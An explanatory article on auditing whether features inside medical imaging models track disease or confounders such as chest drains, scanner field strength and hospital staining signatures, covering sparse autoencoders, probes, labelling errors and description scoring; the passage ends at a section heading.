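# Checking whether the internal features of medical imaging models track disease or confounders

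## What a feature is and why its meaning has to be checked

Medical imaging models turn a radiograph, a scan or a tissue slide into numbers. Interpretability methods split those numbers into features, which are directions or units inside the model whose activation researchers can measure for each image. A person or a program then names each feature, for example "pleural effusion". But a feature with a clinical name may respond to something that only accompanies the disease, such as a treatment device, a scanner or the patient's age. Such a factor is called a confounder, and it is also a shortcut if the model uses it to predict the disease. An audit of features has five steps: labeling the likely confounders, describing what activates each feature, naming the feature, testing whether it tracks the disease or a confounder, and testing whether the model's output depends on the feature.

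### The collapsed lung and the chest drain

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air fills the pleural cavity, the space between the lung and the chest wall. Injuries, infections and medical procedures can all cause one, and according to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*, some forms lead to cardiovascular collapse and respiratory failure if untreated. A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube inserted between the ribs to let the air out. The drain shows up clearly on a radiograph, but the pneumothorax may appear only as a faint line where the lung's edge has come away from the chest wall.

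A classifier learns from images and disease labels without being told which part of each image justifies the label. If most patients with a pneumothorax also have a drain, the classifier can easily score well by detecting drains. Such a classifier is close to useless in a hospital, because a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis.

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, measured the problem on NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs. A radiologist reviewed the errors of an existing neural network, noticed that undrained pneumothoraces were common among the missed cases, and then labelled which pneumothoraces in the test set had a chest drain. The network's AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen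 healthy one, with 0.5 as chance) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected how well the network detected cases that doctors had already treated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues allow that part of this gap may arise because small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see, and radiologists often miss them too, so the gap does not quite prove that the network relies on drains. A stronger test also varies whether the control images show drains. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) had drain labels for both groups. A drain was visible in 74.9% of their 677 images with a one-sided pneumothorax and in 12.7% of 2,302 controls. One of their algorithms reached an AUROC of 0.856 when the cases had drains and the controls had none.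 When the controls had drains and the cases had none, it could not tell the two groups apart, whatever the size of the pneumothorax. Difficulty alone does not explain this result well, although some controls with drains may have had a little air left that no radiograph would show.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect in networks trained on CheXpert, another large public collection. Their AUROC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. When the same networks were tested on NIH-CXR14, the gap widened to 0.81 against 0.66. Drains can also create what looks like a demographic bias. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a significant difference in pneumothorax detection between men and women disappeared once the researchers balanced the data by drain.

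*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports a counter-example, a commercial model trained on 124 separately labelled findings, including drains. Its AUROC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 without drains. The result needs outside confirmation, because the vendor paid for the study and employed most of its authors, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. Still, a model trained to label drains separately is plausibly less likely to confuse them with pneumothorax.

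Newer models have not outgrown the problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models of the CLIP type, which learn by matching images with text. They asked each model whether a radiograph lay closer to a phrase naming the disease or to "Chest No Findings". Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted so that 0 means random guessing. Five of the six scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher when the pneumothorax cases had drains. (The paper's abstract counts all six, but its results make an exception of CXR-CLIP, which did no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset and so had little to lose.)

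In a follow-up, *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap in one of these models, MedCLIP. They trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers, on the activations of its frozen image encoder. The final probe reached 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. It's hard to know how much weight to give this, because a program had produced the drain labels for the healthy images, and when Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images themselves, three labelled "no drain" contained one.

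### From an image to a feature

Most of this evidence comes from comparing a model's disease scores on different groups of patients. Pedersen and colleagues trained probes on activations inside MedCLIP, but only to score images for the disease. A feature audit examines what the activations themselves respond to. A neural network passes an image's pixels through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers. The list that represents the whole image, or one patch of it, is the embedding. In *SCALE* (2026), a study of cancer pathology, the embedding of one small tile of a tissue slide has 1,536 numbers.

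An embedding usually can't be interpreted by looking for what makes each of its numbers go up, because a single number, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual explanation, called superposition. A network has far more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap. The overlap causes few problems as long as any one image contains only a few of the concepts.

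Suppose an embedding has two numbers but must represent four things: a drain, air beside the lung, surgical clips and a pacemaker. The network assigns each a direction, such as (0.6, 0.8) for the drain and (−0.8, 0.6) for the air. An image with a drain of strength 10 and air of strength 5 then has the embedding 10 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (2, 11).

| Unit | Direction | Direction times (2, 11) | Activation |
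|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | 10 |
| Air beside the lung | (−0.8, 0.6) | 5 | 5 |
| Surgical clips | (−0.6, −0.8) | −10 | 0 |
| Pacemaker | (0.8, −0.6) | −5 | 0 |

Neither number can be interpreted alone, because the first goes up for both drains and pacemakers, and the second for both drains and air. The packing can also lose information. If the signals for a drain and surgical clips are equally strong, they cancel out, and neither shows in the embedding.

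A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It is a small network that rebuilds each embedding from a few active units out of a large set. The SAE in *SCALE*, for instance, has 12,288 units for those 1,536 numbers. In the standard form, with x for the embedding, z for the unit activations and x̂ for the rebuilt embedding:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder E has one row per unit, which measures how strongly the embedding points in that unit's direction. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder D has one column per unit, and the rebuilt embedding is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its unit's activation. The vectors b and c are offsets. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over many images to reduce the loss, which is the squared error of the rebuilt embedding plus an L1 penalty. The penalty is the sum of the activations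 multiplied by a chosen weight λ, and it pushes most activations to zero.

In the toy model, both offsets are zero, and the four directions are the rows of E and the columns of D. The last two columns of the table are therefore the encoder's values before and after ReLU. The decoder returns exactly (2, 11), and the activations add up to 15.

The L1 penalty has a side effect. With λ = 2, the exact answer costs 0 + 2 × 15 = 30, while activations of 9 and 4 cost only 2 + 26 = 28. Training therefore settles on values that are too low. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero:

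z = TopK(E(x − b))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The toy model keeps both the drain and the air with k = 2, but only the drain with k = 1, which raises the squared error to 25. The choice of k therefore determines whether the model keeps the fainter sign, which here is the disease. Units in large SAEs can also stop activating. Gao and colleagues saw this happen to up to 90% of units without countermeasures.

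None of these equations uses a disease label, so nothing in them rewards an SAE for separating a disease from a confounder that always appears with it. Suppose that air and drains only ever appeared together, in the proportion above. A single unit pointing along (2, 11) would rebuild the embedding with an activation of about 11.2, while two separate units would need a total activation of 15. The merged unit would therefore have a lower L1 loss, and training a top-k SAE with k = 1 would also favour it. In practice, some patients have a drain or a pneumothorax without the other, which weakens the incentive to merge them but doesn't remove it.

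Accurate rebuilding doesn't show that the units mean anything, either. The SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) account for up to 94% of the variance in the embeddings of models for medical scans. But as Gao and colleagues point out, an SAE of unlimited width could rebuild everything perfectly with one active unit per input and have no meaningful structure. SAEs reduce the mixing of concepts but don't eliminate it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025), a study of language models, still found units that respond to several concepts. The units also have no names. *SCALE* treats each one only as a "candidate" concept, and *MedSAE* (2025), which applies SAEs to MedCLIP, describes matching units to human concepts as "non-trivial".

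### Three claims in one name

Someone who inspects a unit and says "this feature is pneumothorax" could mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A feature's name can be a claim about description, meaning that the name fits the images that activate the feature. This claim may be false even when every image on display fits the name, because the name can be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a language-model feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly because it covered every case in which the feature was active, even though it also covered many in which the feature was not. Similarly, a feature named "pneumothorax" might be active only for large pneumothoraces with a drain beside them. An audit tests this claim in its describing and naming steps.

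The sentence can also mean that the feature tracks the disease, so that its activation still differs between sick and healthy patients when confounders are held fixed. A feature can score well without doing this. In Rueckel and colleagues' study, 74.9% of cases and 12.7% of controls had drains, so a feature that was active for every drain and nothing else would have an AUROC for pneumothorax of (1 + 0.749 − 0.127) / 2, or about 0.81. That is higher than the 0.778 reached in the same study by established algorithms trained only on public data. Among only patients with drains, or only patients without, the feature would score exactly 0.5. The fourth step of an audit makes such comparisons by splitting patients into groups or using statistical tools such as partial correlation. It can only check confounders that have been labelled, so labelling comes first.

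Finally, the sentence can mean that the model relies on the feature to reach its answer. A model encodes a signal if the signal can be read from the activations, and relies on it if changing the signal changes the output. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses this test for reliance and applies the distinction to a CheXpert classifier, among other models. It divides the model into an encoder, which produces the activations, and a readout, which turns them into a score. A signal can be present in the activations without affecting the score.

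Sourget and colleagues saw no grouping by sex, age or race when they plotted the models' embeddings in two dimensions. Yet a linear probe could predict the patient's sex from one model's embeddings with an AUROC of 0.98. On MedCLIP's embeddings, a linear probe reached only 0.59 but a small neural network reached 0.94, so the embeddings contained information about sex that the linear probe mostly missed. Sourget and colleagues note that these results don't show that the models use this information when they classify disease. The last step of an audit tests this by setting the feature to zero (ablation) or adding its direction to the activations (steering), then checking whether the output changes.

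The claims can be true or false in any combination. A feature may be accurately named "chest drain" and still be a serious problem if the model relies on it to detect pneumothorax. Another feature may track the disease faithfully but have no influence on the output, in which case finding it does little to explain how the model reaches its diagnosis.

### Why a heat map does not settle it

A more familiar check is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. It can reveal a possible problem. In *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart MRI, heat maps of the classifier's worst errors marked the structures around the heart and never the heart itself. A heat map is much less informative when it marks a plausible place.

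A chest drain lies in the pleural cavity, where the air of a pneumothorax also collects. A bright patch there on a heat map could mean that the feature responds to air, the drain, or both, so the map isn't enough to name the feature. It also can't show what the feature tracks, because that takes a comparison between patients who differ in the disease but are alike in the confounder, and a heat map describes one image at a time. Heat maps can't show whether the model relies on the feature either. A map of where the feature is active leaves out the model's output, while a map of the prediction includes the output but doesn't separate the feature from everything else the model found at that spot.

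A model can learn to mark the right place in an image and still be biased. Rueckel and colleagues trained their final algorithm on images in which people had traced the edge of the collapsed lung, and the algorithm marks the affected region with a box. The earlier version scored 0.767 on drained cases and 0.601 on undrained ones. The final version scored 0.892 and 0.831, so the gap narrowed but did not close.

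Some confounders are spread over the whole image. Pedersen and colleagues distinguish these diffuse shortcuts, such as a scanner's noise pattern, from localised ones, such as a drain. A classifier that used scanner noise could produce a heat map centred on the lungs, and a radiologist would have no reason to object to it.

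## Listing the confounders and labelling them in the data

An audit starts with a written list of anything that might accompany the disease in the images, and a plan for labelling each item. Most of these confounders are by-products of ordinary hospital work, and published cases are a good guide to finding them.

### What belongs on the list

Chest drains are the best-known treatment device, but staff also add objects to an image before diagnosis. In mammography, they stick a small metal triangle on the skin over a lump they can feel, and a circle over a mole. Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz (2024), in *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography*, counted such objects in EMBED, a public collection of 398,458 mammograms. Triangles appeared in about 1% of normal images and 8% of images with a finding. For spot compression, in which a device flattens one suspicious area for a closer look,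 the figures were 2% and 28%. Their screening classifier tended to flag any image with a triangle, and its AUROC fell from 0.86 overall to 0.79 on those images. Breast implants lowered it further, to 0.72, but they were no more common in images with findings, so there is less reason to suspect them as a shortcut.

Text and measuring marks can have the same effect. In fetal ultrasound, the sonographer freezes the picture, types a label on it and places calipers, small crosses that mark the two ends of a distance to be measured. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, trained a network on such pictures to outline organs. Its outlines of the fetal head overlapped with a doctor's by 77% on the original test images and by 71% after the researchers erased the text and calipers. In video recordings, the outline shifted while the sonographer was adding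 the marks, even though the picture underneath was frozen. Chest radiographs have similar marks, metal tokens in the corners of the image, which *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) uses as its example of a spurious feature.

Dermatologists circle suspicious moles in ink and lay rulers beside them. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite an experiment in which drawing skin markings on the images could flip a network's output. They also cite networks for COVID-19 that had learned the patient's position during the scan. Position and projection (the direction the X-rays pass through the body) often indicate how ill someone is, because staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed. Illness can also affect image quality, and Lin and colleagues mention that a Parkinson's tremor can blur an MRI scan.

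The list should also include age, sex and body build. Networks can infer some of these from an image, and these traits often correlate with both the disease and how a hospital handles it. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from orthopaedics. Scanners and tissue stains also belong on the list, and the evidence for them is the most systematic.

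### Sorting the list by cause

Every item on such a list is associated with the disease, but for different reasons, and the reason determines how an auditor should handle it. The word "confounder" doesn't reliably convey that reason, because authors use it differently. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, reserve it for a common cause of two things. *From Signals to Causes* (2026) applies it to scanners, protocols and other factors that change the image without changing the disease. It is safer to record what causes what for each item.

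Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and also changes how a healthy brain looks. Comparing patients of the same age removes the part of the association between a feature and the disease that is due to age alone. An auditor should not match patients on a consequence of the disease, however. Among patients with equal amounts of air beside the lung, even a perfect pneumothorax feature would look worthless. Drains and ink circles appear only after a doctor has suspected or treated something, so a model should not depend on them.

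Selection by site can also introduce a confounder. In *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, Kooi (2022) imagines two hospitals that contribute lung scans. One uses only Siemens scanners and serves an area with many smokers, and the other uses only Philips scanners. In the combined data, nodules typical of smokers are correlated with Siemens scanners, though neither causes the other.

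To decide whether a model may use such a link, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which the model will be used and asking whether the link would still be there. They divide the image into X_Z, the marks that the disease itself leaves, and X_A, the marks that reveal something else about the patient, such as age or hospital. With Y for the disease label, a dataset is free of bias if

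P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

In other words, someone who already knows the disease's own marks learns nothing more about the label from the other marks. Age breaks this rule in Alzheimer's disease, but the link between age and the disease will hold in any clinic, and Jones and colleagues argue that forcing a model to ignore age would make it worse. In their contrasting example, unequal access to dermatology clinics distorts how often skin cancer appears in each racial group's images. Telling these two situations apart requires knowing how the hospital collected the data.

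A model may legitimately use age to predict Alzheimer's disease, but auditors still shouldn't label a feature that responds to age as "Alzheimer's disease".

Anatomy needs particular care for this reason. Heart size is the finding itself in cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), but it is a possible confounder in pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), because heart failure both enlarges the heart and makes fluid collect. That link would probably hold in a new hospital, so by the test of Jones and colleagues, a classifier could reasonably treat a large heart as weak evidence of fluid. But "pleural effusion" is the wrong name for a feature that responds to heart size, and such a feature would miss fluid caused by an infection. The heart also looks larger on bedside radiographs, where it usually lies further from the detector. If that explains the association between heart size and effusion,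 the association depends on how a hospital takes its images and may well not hold elsewhere.

Holding a factor fixed can also create an association. Castro and colleagues show that two unrelated causes become associated among cases that share their common effect, which they call a collider. Chest drains are a collider because doctors insert them for fluid (effusion) as well as air (pneumothorax). Among patients with drains, those without a pneumothorax will often have had fluid instead. A feature that responds to the absence of fluid could then seem to track pneumothorax in that group. An audit that splits patients by drain therefore also needs labels for effusion.

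A first list for pneumothorax on chest radiographs might look like this:

| Candidate | Why it goes along with pneumothorax | Where a label can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | Doctors treat pneumothorax with drains | Hand labelling, or a trained detector |
| Pleural effusion | It is another reason for a drain | Disease labels |
| Projection and position | Staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed | File header |
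| Scanner and site markers | Hospitals differ in equipment and in patients | File header, hospital code |
| Age, sex and build | Some forms mostly affect tall, thin young men | Patient record |

### Field strength and orientation in breast MRI

When the list of confounders is long, it helps to know which ones a network is likely to pick up. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a public collection of breast MRI scans from more than 900 cancer patients, which included over 100 variables about the patients, devices and protocols. The task was to tell slices that contain a tumour from slices that don't. For each usable variable, the researchers built training and validation sets in which it matched the label perfectly. For example, all the tumour slices might come from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and all the tumour-free slices from 3-tesla scanners.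 The test set had no such pattern.

They report results for five variables, with two kinds of network:

| Variable matched to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 0.71–0.79 | 0.77–0.82 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70–0.75 | 0.74–0.77 |
| Ethnicity | 0.81–0.85 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Menopause status | 0.71–0.85 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Field strength | 0.99 | 0.52–0.55 |
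| Vertical orientation | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Field strength and orientation dominated. The networks classified every 1.5-tesla image as a tumour and every 3-tesla image as tumour-free, and ten repetitions with different patients gave much the same result. Won and colleagues note that people can't tell the two kinds apart by eye, so a radiologist looking through them would not have listed field strength as a confounder.

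These results show which signals a network learns easily when they correlate perfectly with the label, but not how often such correlations occur. In this collection, the scanner could hardly predict the label by itself, because one patient's scan normally supplies slices with both labels. The researchers created the flipped images themselves during processing. In a real dataset, an easily learned signal such as field strength is a danger to the extent that it correlates with the disease, which an auditor can check with a simple count.

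### Hospital signatures in pathology

In pathology, the correlations arise unintentionally. A laboratory freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin, slices it, stains it and scans the slide, and each step leaves traces. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, measured these traces in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection that includes slides from many hospitals. For six types of cancer, they trained networks to identify which hospital a slide came from. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer, and stayed above 0.850 after the usual methods of evening out the stain colours. A network given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of the result.

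Hospitals in TCGA also differ in their patients' age, ancestry, body weight and stage of disease, so a network that recognises the hospital can guess at all of these. To see how much this inflates published results, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 clinical, genetic and demographic characteristics, dividing the slides in two ways. The standard division mixes slides from one hospital across training and test data, while the stricter one keeps all of a hospital's slides in one or the other. Networks could predict 56 of the characteristics under the standard division, but 20 of these were no longer detectable under the stricter one. In breast cancer, the AUROC for ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507. Characteristics with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade, mostly remained predictable. Some of the losses may be due to chance, since a few of the mutations were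 rare.

*Biased data, biased AI* gave an early reason to doubt that foundation models, which developers pretrain on large and varied collections, would do better. Embeddings from a network pretrained on images of everyday objects could be used to identify, with 70% accuracy, which of more than 140 institutions had supplied a TCGA slide. Accuracy rose to over 86% with embeddings from a network trained on TCGA to classify cancers.

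Kömen, de Jong and colleagues tested 20 current pathology foundation models in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026). According to BIFOLD, one of the Berlin institutes involved, the hospital could be read from the models' embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. The team also looked at which images lie close together in each model's embeddings. Their robustness index measures how far an image's neighbours share its tissue or cancer type as opposed to its hospital, with 1 as full robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives the range over the 20 models as 0.463 to 0.877, and a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. (An earlier version of the index, in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), had a different scale, on which any score above 1 meant that biology outweighed the hospital. Only one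 of ten models, Virchow2, passed that mark.)

The accuracy figures show that the models encode the hospital, but not that their diagnoses rely on it. BIFOLD describes one case of such reliance, in which a classifier confidently called a malignant patch normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) later reported that extra training raised the index of every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366, and that the scores converged at around 0.9.

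Some features of a pathology model will very likely respond to which hospital a slide came from. A hospital code is enough to find these features, but it doesn't separate the effects of stain, scanner and patients. With a label for each, an auditor can distinguish a feature that responds to the scanner, which the auditor might later mask, from one that responds to a real difference in the tissue.

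### Making the missing labels

Some labels come with the images. Kooi notes that the header of a DICOM file, the standard format for medical scans, records technical settings such as the tube voltage and the number of slices. Developers can also compute properties such as sharpness from the pixels. Supplied labels still need checking. Schueppert and colleagues found that the spot compression tag supplied with EMBED missed many images.

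No header records whether a patient has a chest drain, but researchers can search the radiologists' reports for mentions of one. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes how researchers searched one collection's reports for terms such as "pigtail catheter" and "thoracostomy tube". They used the results to train a drain detector, which they then ran on NIH-CXR14, a collection without drain labels. Radiologists can leave a plainly visible drain out of a report, so a missing term is weak evidence that the patient has none.

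Hand labelling is slower but doesn't always require a radiologist. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two people without medical training studied guidelines and then labelled 3,709 pneumothorax images from NIH-CXR14 for chest drains. The team kept the 3,543 images on which both said they were sure. A detector trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.92 on further images that the pair had labelled and 0.90 on images that a radiologist had labelled. On a second collection, the pair's labels for feeding and breathing tubes agreed only moderately with the existing ones. Cheplygina and colleagues recommend such labels for training, but warn against using them to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

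A detector trained on a small set of hand labels can label the rest of a collection, but its quality varies with the object and the number of examples. Schueppert and colleagues labelled 22,012 mammograms by hand, and their detector reached an average AUROC of 0.993. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, had far fewer drain labels for CheXpert, and their detector reached an AUROC of 0.84 on a test set of 60 images. If half of those images showed a drain, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.74 to 0.94, so it's hard to tell how good the detector is.

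Kina and Petersen dealt with this by discarding uncertain cases. They kept an image only if its drain score was below the 10th percentile or above the 90th percentile of scores on their validation set. If scores on the full collection had a similar spread, they discarded about four fifths of the images. The remaining labels should be much more reliable, but they cover only obvious drains and obviously drain-free chests, so they would not test how a feature responds to a faint or half-hidden drain.

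They built a test set of 100 images from what remained, with 25 for each of the four combinations of disease and drain. Half of the patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, and so do half of those without, so a feature that responds only to drains scores an AUROC of 0.5 for pneumothorax. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had only three of these groups in their test sets. They had no patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, so they couldn't check whether a drain alone causes a false positive.

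That fourth group is usually the rarest, and it limits the size of the whole set. When an auditor compares 25 patients with 25 others, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.14. An auditor can use a balanced set to find out what a feature responds to, but not to predict how many patients a model would misdiagnose in practice, because the set is unlike any real hospital's patients.

### What labelling errors do to the results

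In an invented example, 500 patients have a pneumothorax and 500 don't. In the first group 350 patients have a drain, and in the second 50 do. A detector finds 80% of the drains and wrongly reports a drain in 10% of the patients who don't have one.

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| With a drain | 350 (70%) | 50 (10%) |
| Labelled "drain" | 295 (59%) | 85 (17%) |
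| Labelled "no drain" | 205 | 415 |
| Labelled "no drain" but with a drain | 70 | 10 |

The true difference in drain rates is 60 percentage points, and the measured one is 42. In general, if the detector makes errors at the same rates in both groups,

measured difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is 60 × (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 42. The errors make drains look less closely tied to the disease than they are.

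Labelling errors do more harm when the auditor uses the labels to hold drains fixed. The feature that is active for every drain and nothing else scores 0.5 when drains are truly held fixed. But among patients labelled "no drain", 34% of those with a pneumothorax actually have a drain, against 2% of the others, so the feature scores 0.66. Among those labelled "drain", it scores 0.74. An auditor who trusted the labels would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks the disease even with drains held fixed.

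The formula also fails if the error rates differ between the groups, which may well happen when one group has hand labels and the other has a detector's. Pedersen and colleagues had this combination for NIH-CXR14, and some of the detector's labels were wrong. Suppose that the 500 patients with a pneumothorax have perfect hand labels, while the others are labelled by a detector that misses 20% of drains but never reports a false one. The measured rates are then 70% and 8%, a difference of 62 points instead of the true 60. Before using such labels, an auditor can have someone check a random sample from each of the four groups by hand and estimate the error rates separately.

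## Finding what each feature responds to

Once the confounders have labels, an auditor can describe the features. The descriptions are free text at this stage, because a fixed list of medical terms may have no entry for a piercing or an inverted image. A person or a language model compares images that activate the feature with images that don't, and writes down how they differ. The auditor then scores the description on other images.

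### Choosing where to measure activations

Many imaging models are transformers, which compute an embedding for each patch of an image at every layer. They often compute a class token, an extra embedding for the whole image. An SAE trained on class tokens gives each feature one activation per image. An SAE trained on patch embeddings gives each feature one activation per patch, and the auditor can overlay these on the image as a map. The auditor can use the map to rule out some descriptions of the feature, but not to tell whether it responds to a drain or to the air around it.

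To rank whole images by a patch-level feature, the auditor has to combine the feature's activations across patches. In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues ranked blood-cell images by the number of patches in which a feature was active. This count favours large structures, so the highest activation in any one patch may be a better guide for something thin, such as a drain.

They also compared layers. At layer 2 of 12, their SAE had 85 features whose average activation passed a chosen threshold. The number rose to 1,253 at layer 7, 2,936 at layer 11 and about 15,000 at the last layer. They settled on layer 11 as a compromise, but these counts are weak grounds for the choice because a strongly active feature isn't necessarily meaningful. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) used layer 18 of 24 in a pathology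 model. In an audit of a particular classifier, the natural choice is the layer whose activations the classifier uses.

Zafeiriou and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn different features. Anyone who retrains an SAE therefore has to describe its features again.

### Scoring a description

The usual score is detection F1. A judge, normally a language model, receives the description and a set of new images, typically half with the feature active and half without. It marks the images that fit the description, and the auditor compares these marks with the real activations:

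precision = active images that fit / all images that fit

recall = active images that fit / all active images

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that marked half the images at random would score about 0.5, while one that marked every image would score 0.67, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. A description vague enough to fit every image can therefore score well above 0.5.

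Suppose a feature responds only to chest drains, but the describer has called it "pneumothorax". In Rueckel and colleagues' data, about 63% of images with a drain showed a pneumothorax, against 8% of those without one. The table applies these proportions to 100 active and 100 inactive images, with a judge that makes no mistakes. In the second row, the auditor has chosen the inactive images so that 63 of them also show a pneumothorax, but no drain.

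| Description | Inactive images | Active images that fit | Inactive images that fit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumothorax" | Random | 63 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| "Pneumothorax" | Matched | 63 | 63 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| "Chest drain" | Either | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the inactive images are chosen at random, the wrong description gets a fairly good score of 0.74. Testing "chest drain" as well would make the difference obvious, but a describer usually proposes only one description.

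Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, derive a general version of this problem. Let φ be the F1 that the feature would score with the right description. Let c be the probability that an image fitting the right description also fits the wrong one, and assume that the probability is the same in the other direction. If the feature's errors are unrelated to this overlap, then

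F1 of the wrong description ≈ c × φ

A score of 0.72 could therefore come from a correct description of an imprecise feature (φ = 0.72), or from a wrong description of a precise one (c = 0.8 and φ = 0.9). Meissen and colleagues conclude that the score can't rule out a correlated confounder.

### Composite features on chest radiographs

This line of work in radiology started in 2024 with SAE-Rad, a system that Abdulaal and colleagues built to write reports. They trained an SAE with 49,152 features on the class tokens of RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on chest radiographs. For each feature, they took the radiologists' reports on the 10 images that activated it most and asked the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe what the reports had in common. To report on a new radiograph, Claude combined the descriptions of the features that the image activated.

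Some of the features respond to findings and devices that a report should mention, such as pleural effusions and pacemakers. Others are more revealing to an auditor. One responds to inverted radiographs (usually meaning black and white are swapped), another to piercings, a third to lines in the right jugular vein together with sternotomy wires, and a fourth to radiographs of women with no pathology.

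The auditor can immediately list inversion and piercings as confounders. The other two features are composites, and their descriptions need more care. Sternotomy wires hold the breastbone together after heart surgery, and many patients also have a jugular line in the days that follow. The feature might respond only to the line and wires together, to either one, or to something else typical of patients who recently had surgery, such as a bedside radiograph. All three explanations could produce the same top 10 images. To separate the effects of the line and the wires, the auditor can compare the feature's average activation in patients with only a line, only wires, both, or neither.

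The main risk with the feature for healthy women is that an auditor might shorten its description to "no pathology" and lose the information about sex. If a classifier relied on this feature to recognise healthy chests and had no similar feature for men, it might raise more false alarms in men.

The wording of the prompt can also lead a language model to combine separate findings into one description. Abdulaal and colleagues told Claude to join multiple elements with "and" and to avoid "or". In the example they print, eight of the 10 reports mention an enlarged heart, five mention an abnormal aorta and two mention neither. (Claude counted seven enlarged hearts, but its own list has eight.) Claude's final description requires both findings, but only five of the reports mention both.

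A detection test might have exposed such a description, but Abdulaal and colleagues mainly judged their descriptions by the quality of the finished reports. Report quality is a poor test for confounding because if SAE-Rad described a drain feature as "pneumothorax", the description would often add a correct sentence to the report, since most patients with a drain have a pneumothorax.

Human reviewers also find features that respond to a combination of things. In a study by Dasdelen and colleagues, a specialist with about 15 years of experience reviewed 50 features. One of the study's features responds to a type of white blood cell surrounded by tightly packed red cells. Another, typical of one subtype of leukaemia, responds to immature cells with few red cells nearby. The shortage of red cells may be a sign of anaemia, as the researchers suggest, but it could also depend on how thinly a technician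 spread the blood on the slide.

Experts also looked at the 50 features that most distinguished this subtype from another, and recognised only 10 as specific to the disease. For the other subtype, they recognised 32 of 50. The unrecognised features may be real signs of disease that specialists don't use, or confounders, so they are good candidates for further testing.

Even detailed expert labels don't separate things that occur together. Zafeiriou and colleagues trained their SAE to link features to outlines instead of free descriptions. Three pathologists per tissue sample had drawn these outlines around different growth patterns of prostate cancer. The feature sets for six patterns have 89 entries in total but only 69 different features, so some features belong to more than one set. Cords of tumour cells share features with solid tumour groups and areas of dead tissue, because these patterns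 often appeared together in the pathologists' outlines.

### Anatomy and orientation in CT and MRI

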